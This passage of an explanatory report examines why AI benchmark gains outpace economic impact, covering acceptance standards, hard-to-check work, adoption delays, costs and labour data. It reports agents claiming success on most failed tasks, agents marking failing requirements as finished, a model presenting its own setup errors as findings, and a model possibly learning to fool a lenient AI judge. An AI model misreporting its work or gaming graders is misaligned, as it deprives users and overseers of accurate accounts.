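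Having experts pick the files therefore raised scores by about nine points, although with only eight tasks the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 16. An effect of about nine points would make benchmarks that supply the right files somewhat too optimistic, but it is not nearly enough to explain a large measurement gap. The experiment covered only written information, though. No task required persuading a colleague to share something or learning a fact that someone knew but had never written down.

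*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent gets a short description of a programming assignment and has to learn the details from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

When GPT-6 Astra and another model got the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests. The share of assignments they fully completed didn't change. Missing information had caused many individual features to fail, but other problems still prevented a finished product. Agents left features incomplete even after getting the information they needed, and 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests.

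Some of the remaining trouble may be organizational, such as keeping track of what a colleague asked for. But organizational trouble can't explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index, where agents work alone from a complete brief. Fable 5 failed the engagement ring project even though nobody withheld information or had to approve anything.

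## The view that judgment and the standard of acceptance hold AI back

Fable 5 failed the engagement ring project because the ring's prongs were crude. No test program would have detected that the prongs looked wrong, so the agent had to notice this itself, as a jeweler would. A ring with crude prongs is of little use to a client, even if the rest of it is fine.

Cases like this suggest two explanations for the measurement gap. One is that AI is weaker at work that can't be quickly checked for correctness. The other is that clients and employers reject or redo work that meets only most of their requirements, so AI can improve steadily for a long time before it becomes valuable. Either could be true without the other. An AI might be as good at design as at coding but still make one unacceptable mistake in every project, or it might have poor taste but work for clients who accept the results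 anyway.

### Why open-ended work is hard to train on

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from differences that its grades reflect. Programs easily supply such grades in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America reports that the method is harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when it takes a long time to find out, as with the choice of a new research direction. A laboratory may need a year to find out whether a direction was any good.

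Experts can grade open-ended work, but they disagree. On GDPval, two experts who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time. If each independently picks the better piece with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, so q ≈ 0.82

Wrong verdicts cancel some of the right ones and shrink the average training signal to 2q − 1, or about 0.65, of its full strength. The model then needs roughly 1/0.65² ≈ 2.4 times as many graded attempts to learn the same amount. The experts' time is a bigger problem than their disagreement. At the 109 minutes per judgment OpenAI reported, grading 10,000 attempts would take about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work for one person.

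An AI judge is much cheaper, but its errors may not average out. The judge on the Remote Labor Index passed at least 28 of GPT-5.5's projects that people had rejected. A model trained on such judgments could learn to submit attractive pictures with a broken 3D file, because the judge would reward that as highly as good work.

### Three of a researcher's own tasks

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks that people at Epoch had already done. Ho wanted tasks that would be fairly hard for AI, because they needed things like long planning, creativity or taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each in February 2026, and counted it as done only if he would use the result. The agents failed all three:

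| Task | Result | Ho's odds of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | Working site with wrong forecasts and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from survey data | Readable, but with so many small faults that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

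Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need to come up with an idea for the article, because Ho had already published his own version, and he gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared. Its first draft had also explained why forecasters underestimated AI progress in cybersecurity, and Ho could find no justification for any of the explanation.

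Only the article depends mainly on judgment. Anyone can check whether a footnote matches the original and compare the rebuilt model's forecasts with the published ones. Ho's test is therefore better evidence that a demanding standard of acceptance holds AI back than that AI is especially weak at work that is hard to check. The standard was demanding for good reason, since at one point ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

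Ho's forecasts do assume that open-ended work will take longer. He finds the article much easier than the website, but he expected AI to master it last, partly because AI companies can't steadily improve a skill without measuring it. He also pointed to the smaller market for writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives about $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing. AI may write worse than it codes partly because companies have had less reason to work on its writing.

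### Eleven tasks, graded as an employee's work

Epoch AI ran a larger office trial, the Epoch Automation Reports, in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models each had one attempt per task and no human help. Each model got its own workspace and Google account and about the same context as a new hire, so most failures probably reflect the models' ability rather than missing access.

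The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. Both did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results of a pilot experiment in which it had to test other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce before answering, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra had the technical skill to run the experiment, but it didn't recognize that so many blank answers were suspicious, as a researcher would have. Nothing in the software marked them as a mistake in the setup.

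Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was more a matter of taste. It had many examples of Epoch's style, yet it produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The basic chart task that Epoch dropped required little taste, which may be why AI reached an acceptable standard there first.

Agents also misjudge their work when a program could check it. The software company Zapier tests agents on routine work across several business apps. In one analysis, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, agents reported success in 72% of failures with Opus, 84% with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Gemini. A program checked the results in the apps afterwards. Better automatic checks will therefore help only if agents run them and accept the results.

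Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were among the six models that failed Hong's repeat of the trial in November. A pass-or-fail verdict can hide a lot of progress, because a model could go from meeting 65% of the requirements to 85% and still fail.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. In one judgment task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review.

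A good evaluation is hard to recognize quickly. In January, METR had to remove or revise dozens of its own tasks, mostly because of flaws that are easy to miss until somebody attempts the task. The meaning of a zero score also depends on how human proposals would score, since METR's staff probably discard many of their own ideas.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Researchers can measure this skill by comparing models' ratings with experts' ratings, as in LMCA, a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, LMCA has 560 texts that each defend a position, for example in decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rate each argument using a seven-dimension rubric. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

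The experts provided 2,140 ratings, about 1.5 per argument, so models are often judged against the opinion of one or two people. Anthropic reports that, to check the ratings, four to six people independently rated each of roughly 50 arguments and then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. Random differences between experts limit how well any model can score. If two experts' ratings correlated at 0.6, even a model that rated every argument at its true quality would correlate at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with either expert. Correlation also ignores how harsh a judge is, so a model that rated every argument two points too high would score no worse.

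In an earlier test, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem before the model's release. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement these insights. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. GPT-6 Astra made much the same mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment, so the weakness is not limited to one company's model or one employer's standards.

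### How a small improvement can produce a large effect

Hong and colleagues offer the standard of acceptance as a possible reason why AI's economic impact lags. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Take assignments with twenty requirements each, and suppose an AI meets every requirement with probability p, independently of the others. Its average rubric score is p, but the share of assignments that need no correction is p²⁰:

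| Average rubric score | Assignments that meet all twenty requirements | Expected number out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| 75% | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| 85% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 12% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 36% | 3.9 |
| 99% | 82% | 9.0 |

If the score rose by five points every three months, it would go from 65% to 85% in a year, but an employer who wanted finished work would barely notice. Over the next six months, the share of acceptable assignments would rise from 4% to 36%, even though the score was still rising at the same rate.

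This may be why pass rates on the Remote Labor Index rose so quickly, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. If each project had twenty requirements, p would only have had to rise from 83% to 91% and then to 96%. This is only an illustration, because the index has no such rubric and the agents' software and budgets also changed. The formula also describes errors that build up over a long task, but pass rates on the index didn't fall with project length, so a high standard is the more plausible explanation there.

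In practice, some requirements are harder than others, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the 65% score partly reflects the easier ones. For example, AI could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Suppose an AI always meets nineteen of a job's twenty requirements but meets the last, a professional-looking design, only one time in ten. Its average score is 95.5%, but clients accept only 10% of its work. Further progress in coding or arithmetic would change neither figure, because the rejections would all come from weak judgment about design.

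The threshold also affects training. At 65%, an AI rewarded only for perfect work would earn a reward about once in 5,500 attempts, too rarely to learn much. Zapier counts a task as completed only if it passes every check, but suggests using the share of checks passed as the reward in training. A model can then learn at every level of performance, though it is also rewarded for gains that an employer may not care about.

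Value should therefore arrive in steps for a single task, as it did when Epoch began to automate part of its chart-making. But thousands of tasks have different standards, and if AI meets them at different times, the total value across the economy could rise smoothly.

### Whether hard-to-check work is improving more slowly

Todd (2026) makes the main objection in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, arguing that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check. On LMCA, models have improved steadily for three years, and Todd extrapolates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work from the company Harvey. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.

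Todd also questions the mechanism, arguing that checking is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work on open-ended tasks, only more slowly. He also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. This fits the general factor that Zhu found across benchmarks, since models that did well on technical tests mostly did well on economic ones too. Researchers are also trying to supply grades for tasks that are hard to check. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, they examine whether the expert ratings in LMCA can improve models' reasoning as well as measure it.

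Some of Todd's evidence supports less than it seems to. In one benchmark of "research taste", models design experiments to improve an outcome, such as how well a model does a particular task after extra training. Models with better taste reach the same result with less computing power. Performance began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But the benchmark can measure taste only because each experiment produces a number within a reasonable time. A company choosing a research direction for the next three years has no such number, and neither did METR's staff when they looked for useful evaluations.

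Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. The disagreement is largely about how long the lag will last. If it stays at two years, AI's weaker judgment explains why it fails at much paid work today but gives little reason to expect it to fail at that work in 2029. The lag could last much longer if it grows as companies put more effort into checkable work. Current evidence covers too few kinds of open-ended work to settle this.

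In one example from finance, AI appears to have crossed an acceptance threshold quickly. Todd reports that the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, Griffin said that agents were doing in hours or days work that would usually take people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. This is one executive's impression, and financial analysis is easier to check than a poem. But the analysis also requires judgment, such as deciding what profit margin is plausible for a business.

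### How far to trust one office's standard

Epoch's trial is small. Even if all 11 tasks are a fair sample of its work and the best model failed every one, the model might still be able to do up to about 24% of such tasks:

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

A model with a true success rate of 24% would fail all 11 about one time in twenty. Dropping the chart task also lowered the apparent success rate, because the best model would usually have passed it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready, no matter how much of the office's work it does.

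Epoch is also an unusual employer. Most offices don't design experiments on AI models, and many would accept a chart that Epoch finds cluttered. Its staff know the house style far better than a model that has seen some examples, and people may judge a machine strictly if it might replace them. But most employers have unwritten preferences, which a new designer also has to learn from past work. Independent evaluators also rejected most of the AI work on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so a high standard of acceptance isn't unique to Epoch.

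Allowing only one attempt with no help is stricter than normal office work. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on his own articles, and "rejected or revised" can mean anything from a wasted day to a small correction. A fairer comparison might give both the AI and a new employee two rounds of comments. Claude still failed when Ho gave it two rounds, but he used a model from before February.

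Partly finished work can also save a lot of time, which is the most serious objection to the idea that AI's value arrives late. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It didn't notice any of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

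This would have been a failed task by the standard of Epoch's trial, but Mollick got months of work done with a few rounds of feedback. He isn't sure whether to blame the AI's taste or his own instructions for the faults. Ho, however, still had a draft of his article that he would rather replace, even after forty comments. The value of unfinished work depends on whether its faults are few and easy to find, which a rubric score of 65% doesn't show.

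## The view that adoption sets the pace

On this view, much of the gap between benchmark scores and economic impact comes from the time firms take to put AI to use. Even a perfect benchmark would not measure that delay.

### What a faster tool does to a working week

Part of the lag is simple arithmetic. Suppose AI can do 24 hours of an analyst's 40-hour week in a tenth of the time. Those 24 hours shrink to 2.4, but the other 16 stay as they were:

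16 + 2.4 = 18.4 hours, and 40 / 18.4 ≈ 2.2

A tool that is ten times as fast therefore makes the analyst 2.2 times as fast. If the analyst also needs six hours to check the AI's work, the week's work takes 24.4 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.6 times.

In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and checking takes up a share c of the original week, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s + c)

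| Situation | Length of the week | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 24 hours' work ten times as fast, with six hours of checking | 24.4 hours | 1.6 |
| The same, but the AI is instant | 22 hours | 1.8 |
| The same as the first, but without checking | 18.4 hours | 2.2 |
| AI does 32 hours' work ten times as fast, with eight hours of checking | 19.2 hours | 2.1 |

Making the AI instant barely helps the analyst, because the AI's work already takes only 2.4 hours. An AI that needs no checking or takes on more of the job helps more. Checking time is partly a result of the measurement gap, since people check AI's work because it makes mistakes. But a better model may not reduce the remaining hours much if they consist of meetings and approvals. In Mercor's survey of bankers, consultants and lawyers, meetings and communication took 28% of working time, or about 11 hours of a 40-hour week.

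The formula also assumes that the analyst fills the saved hours with equally valuable work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On several questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs, but that would once have taken days to make.

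Even these lower figures may be too high. People are bad at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI, and participants in an earlier METR trial overestimated how much AI helped them by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

### The productivity J-curve

Factories took about a generation to get the full benefit of electric motors. A steam engine had driven all the machines through one system of shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand along the shafts. Electric motors let factories put machines wherever suited the work, but someone had to invent the new layout first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that AI, like electricity and computers, will bring gains only after firms have reorganized their work.

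Their argument is partly about how economists measure productivity. The usual method subtracts the contributions of capital and labor from the growth of output and attributes whatever is left to productivity:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

Suppose a company with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign procedures and train colleagues to use AI. Sales fall by 10% while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls too. But the company has also developed a better way of working, which its accounts don't record as an asset. When the ten return to their usual jobs and sales rise to 15% above the original level, the whole increase appears in the statistics as new efficiency, although part of it is the return on the earlier year's investment. Measured productivity therefore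 follows a J-curve, first dipping below its true value and later rising above it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a company buys computers and its market value rises by more than the computers cost, they attribute the difference to training, procedures and other intangible assets that came with the computers. In a later version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting intangibles related to computer hardware and software would make US productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. Share prices also reflect market power and investors' hopes, so some of the extra market value may have nothing to do with better ways of working.

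The dip in productivity is at least partly real. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied US manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33% less productive at first, even after the researchers controlled for many differences between plants. Inventories of half-finished goods also grew, a sign that production was disrupted. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well before.

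Early adopters that survived grew faster in later years. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation difference in AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. These plants used AI for industrial production, before ChatGPT existed. Adopting a chatbot doesn't require moving machines, so the dip could be shallower and shorter in office work. But the study supports the J-curve in a way that national statistics can't, because weak productivity growth in the whole economy is just as compatible with a technology that does very little as with one whose benefits are still to come.

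Like the layout of a factory, the way a firm divides office work into jobs can limit how much time new technology saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a theoretical paper by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), treats production as a series of steps that a firm can divide between people and AI. If a person checks the AI's work after each of five steps, the AI hands over its work five times. Once the AI can reliably do all five in a row, one check at the end may be enough. A small improvement in quality can then save a lot of time, but only if the firm reorganizes people's jobs around the longer series of AI steps. It may even make sense to give the AI a step that a person does better, if that step comes between two steps that the AI does.

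### The cost of fitting AI to a firm

A general model has to learn a firm's prices, procedures and software before it can do the firm's work. Economists call the cost of this the "last mile", after the expensive final stretch of a delivery or telephone network. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* explains it with a small bakery. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their effort checking the quality of ingredients, which a camera and an AI system could do instead. The most that the bakery can save is:

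5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

A custom computer vision system would cost a small bakery far more than it saved, so the bakery should keep checking by eye. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more loaves. Brookings draws on a cost model that covers 414 visual tasks in the US economy. AI could technically do about 80% of vision tasks, but was worth buying for only 23%, measured by the wages paid for them. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one provider served a whole industry at competitive prices, AI would be cheaper than labor for up to 88%.

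The 23% figure is probably too pessimistic for language models. The vision systems in the study needed training for each use, whereas a language model can work from a price list without it. The medical equipment supplier would still have to connect the model to its customer records, test it on old quotes and decide who pays for a wrong discount. Those costs are about the same whether the company sends fifty quotes a year or fifty thousand, so large firms have more reason to bear them.

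AI developers now sell help with this stage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a new business that places engineers inside client organizations to build AI systems. By July, a second acquisition was set to bring its staff to hundreds of such engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI's investment in these engineers suggests that its clients can't easily install AI on their own. But engineers who have solved a problem at one bank can solve it faster at the next, so the new business is also a reason to expect shorter delays.

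Some of what looks like slow adoption may be due to limits in what AI can do. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that US plants not using AI in 2021 most often cited its cost and the lack of a suitable use. A plant manager who sees no use for AI may not have looked for one, or may have looked and found that AI didn't work.

### Whether AI speeds up programmers at all

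Software is the best place to test the adoption view, because programmers took up AI early and almost every step of their work leaves a record. Early studies found little or no productivity gain. In METR's trial in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a larger study, which estimated an average gain of 3.6% across programmers by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers benefited, though beginners used AI for more of their code.

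METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than these estimates. The 19% slowdown was measured in early 2025, so it isn't a reliable estimate for today's agents.

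### More code, few more releases

Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. They combine commits into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. The team periodically publishes a release, a new version for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

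By early 2026, developers had gone through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone. The combined effect of all three shrinks at nearly every stage on the way to a finished product:

| Measure of output | After adoption, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
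| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that more code can't easily make up for a shortage of reviewing. If code becomes 10% cheaper relative to people's time, firms use only about 2.5% more code per hour of human effort.

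The consequences are surprisingly strong. If A is the output of one stage as a multiple of its old level, and human effort stays the same, the estimates for autocomplete imply that the next stage's output rises to:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

When A is very large, the first term vanishes and the result approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. So even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, gives an increase of about 9%. Autocomplete roughly tripled the amount of code, and that is enough to produce almost all of the 9%. In the data, releases rose by 10%.

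Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by a further 20%, more than the formula says is possible from additional code alone. They were able to because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. In this model, producing still more code would barely increase releases, and further progress depends on AI taking over the steps that people now do. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, so there is little reason to trust its exact ceilings.

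The count of releases may also understate progress, because a team that publishes a new version every month will probably keep that schedule when its programmers work faster, but may put more into each version. App store data can help show whether users get more out of the software. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. If these apps were useful, total downloads and ratings of new apps should have risen too, but use in the first three months after launch didn't rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

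Many of the extra apps may be bad. Good ones may also go unnoticed, since people's time and attention didn't double along with the number of apps. App stores also don't include the software that companies write for themselves, where a tool with twelve users can be worth a lot.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

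The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not meeting such a target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a rough sign of faulty code, did not rise.

He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the doubling came at the same time for everyone, so it could be due to better models, AI tools the study didn't track, or something unrelated to AI. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Developers gained 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, where they have to fit new code into a system that has grown since 2012.

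The company got past the checking bottleneck mostly by having people check less. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered about 84%, up from about 19%. In the analyst's week, this is like cutting six hours of checking to three. It works well as long as the AI reviewers catch what people would have caught. The number of reverted changes is a weak test of that, because it misses code that works today but will be hard to understand in two years.

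This is the kind of reorganization the J-curve describes, and it took less than a year. However, the company develops AI features itself and put no limit on its engineers' AI budgets. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what a typical firm would achieve.

The two studies point to different reasons why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that the gain at this company grew as developers used AI more, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three new models came out. That suggests people need time to learn. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their output was stable for months and then jumped when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, which suggests that the earlier models had limited what they could produce. The second result probably deserves more weight, because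 by the last of the three releases only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI, leaving few people for comparison.

At OpenAI, which can redesign both the tool and the work, some developers now get much more done in a day. Epoch AI analyzed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days people contributed, one person's finished changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours, which measure the amount of work in the code, not its value.

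### What an AI attempt costs

A firm also has to pay for the AI, including its failed attempts. When the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, it capped the cost at $150 per project. Freelancers had earned $200 for the median project.

The saving looks like $50, but a client whose AI fails still has to hire the freelancer. If the AI succeeds with probability s, the freelancer charges P, an attempt costs a, and checking the result costs v, then trying the AI first saves money only if:

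s × P > a + v

At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, an attempt at a $200 project is worth $31.60 on average, about a fifth of the $150 spending limit. At the 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2, the attempt is worth $82.60. A typical attempt cost less than $150, because the center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. Even so, AI attempts at the cheaper half of these projects may often have cost more than they were worth. An attempt at a $1,000 project is worth $413 at the higher success rate. Since success on the index didn't fall with project length, AI may make financial sense for large commissions before small ones.

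Falling prices could change this calculation within a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. If freelance work followed the same trend, an attempt that cost $150 would cost $15 to $30 a year later, less than the $31.60 it was worth even at the lower success rate. However, the trend comes mostly from science and mathematics questions. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the data are so sparse that they are compatible with no fall at all.

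Customers also tend to spend the savings on better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about 8% of the median US software engineer's pay, so a firm that gets 50% more work from its engineers can easily afford it. The same spending would be hard to justify for an employee who uses AI to tidy up emails.

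### Businesses, profits and jobs

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. The surveys cover different companies, but both fit the idea that many firms use AI without having changed much, since "using AI" can mean that one employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

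The labor market shows a similar pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks the payrolls of 25,000 US firms, and gives these yearly changes in employment between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and April 2026:

| Workers | Occupations most exposed to AI | Occupations least exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

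Over the whole period, employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by about 3% for all workers and about 18% for the youngest. The youngest made up only 7.4% of employment in these firms, so even a large effect on them hardly changes the total.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the difference. The Stanford lab cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. That counts against the view that these figures show AI replacing young workers, though employees may use AI whether or not their employer encourages it. Lambert and Schindler attribute the drop in junior hiring to remote work.

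The lab also tracks twelve possible signs that AI is causing explosive economic growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of those two, the share of income going to owners of capital, was rising long before chatbots. Productivity growth showed no break from recent years. But AI could make a country noticeably richer without causing explosive growth. These figures also predate the newest agents, which can do far more office work than those of early 2026.

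### $100 billion in revenue

People who think there is little lag can point to AI companies' revenue. Todd counts $100 billion in combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year. Such fast growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms take a generation to adopt a new technology. Unlike electric motors, AI reaches new users through a browser, and an agent that can operate existing software may need little integration. New firms can also build their work around AI from the start, without waiting for older ones to change.

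This is good evidence that customers are buying quickly, but weaker evidence about output. Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it measures what customers pay now, including for experiments they may drop. Annualized revenue of $100 billion is also less than 0.1% of world output, which is over $110 trillion a year.

National accounts add up the value that each firm creates beyond what it buys from others. If an insurer pays an AI company $1 million and sells no more insurance than before, the AI company's contribution rises by up to $1 million and the insurer's falls by $1 million, so total output doesn't grow. It grows only if the insurer does more or better work, or if the people whose time the AI saves do something useful elsewhere.

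Profit can stay flat even when AI works well. Suppose every translation agency in a city uses AI to halve its costs. Because the agencies compete for the same clients, prices also fall by about half, and the clients keep most of the benefit. A survey would show that all the agencies use AI but few earn more from it. Official output figures might rise or fall, depending on how many more translations people order at the lower price and how well statisticians adjust for the price change.

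Spending on AI can also grow much faster than the work it produces. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the software company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. To Anthropic, this looked like explosive growth, but the company's own customers would have noticed, at most, that new features were arriving somewhat faster.
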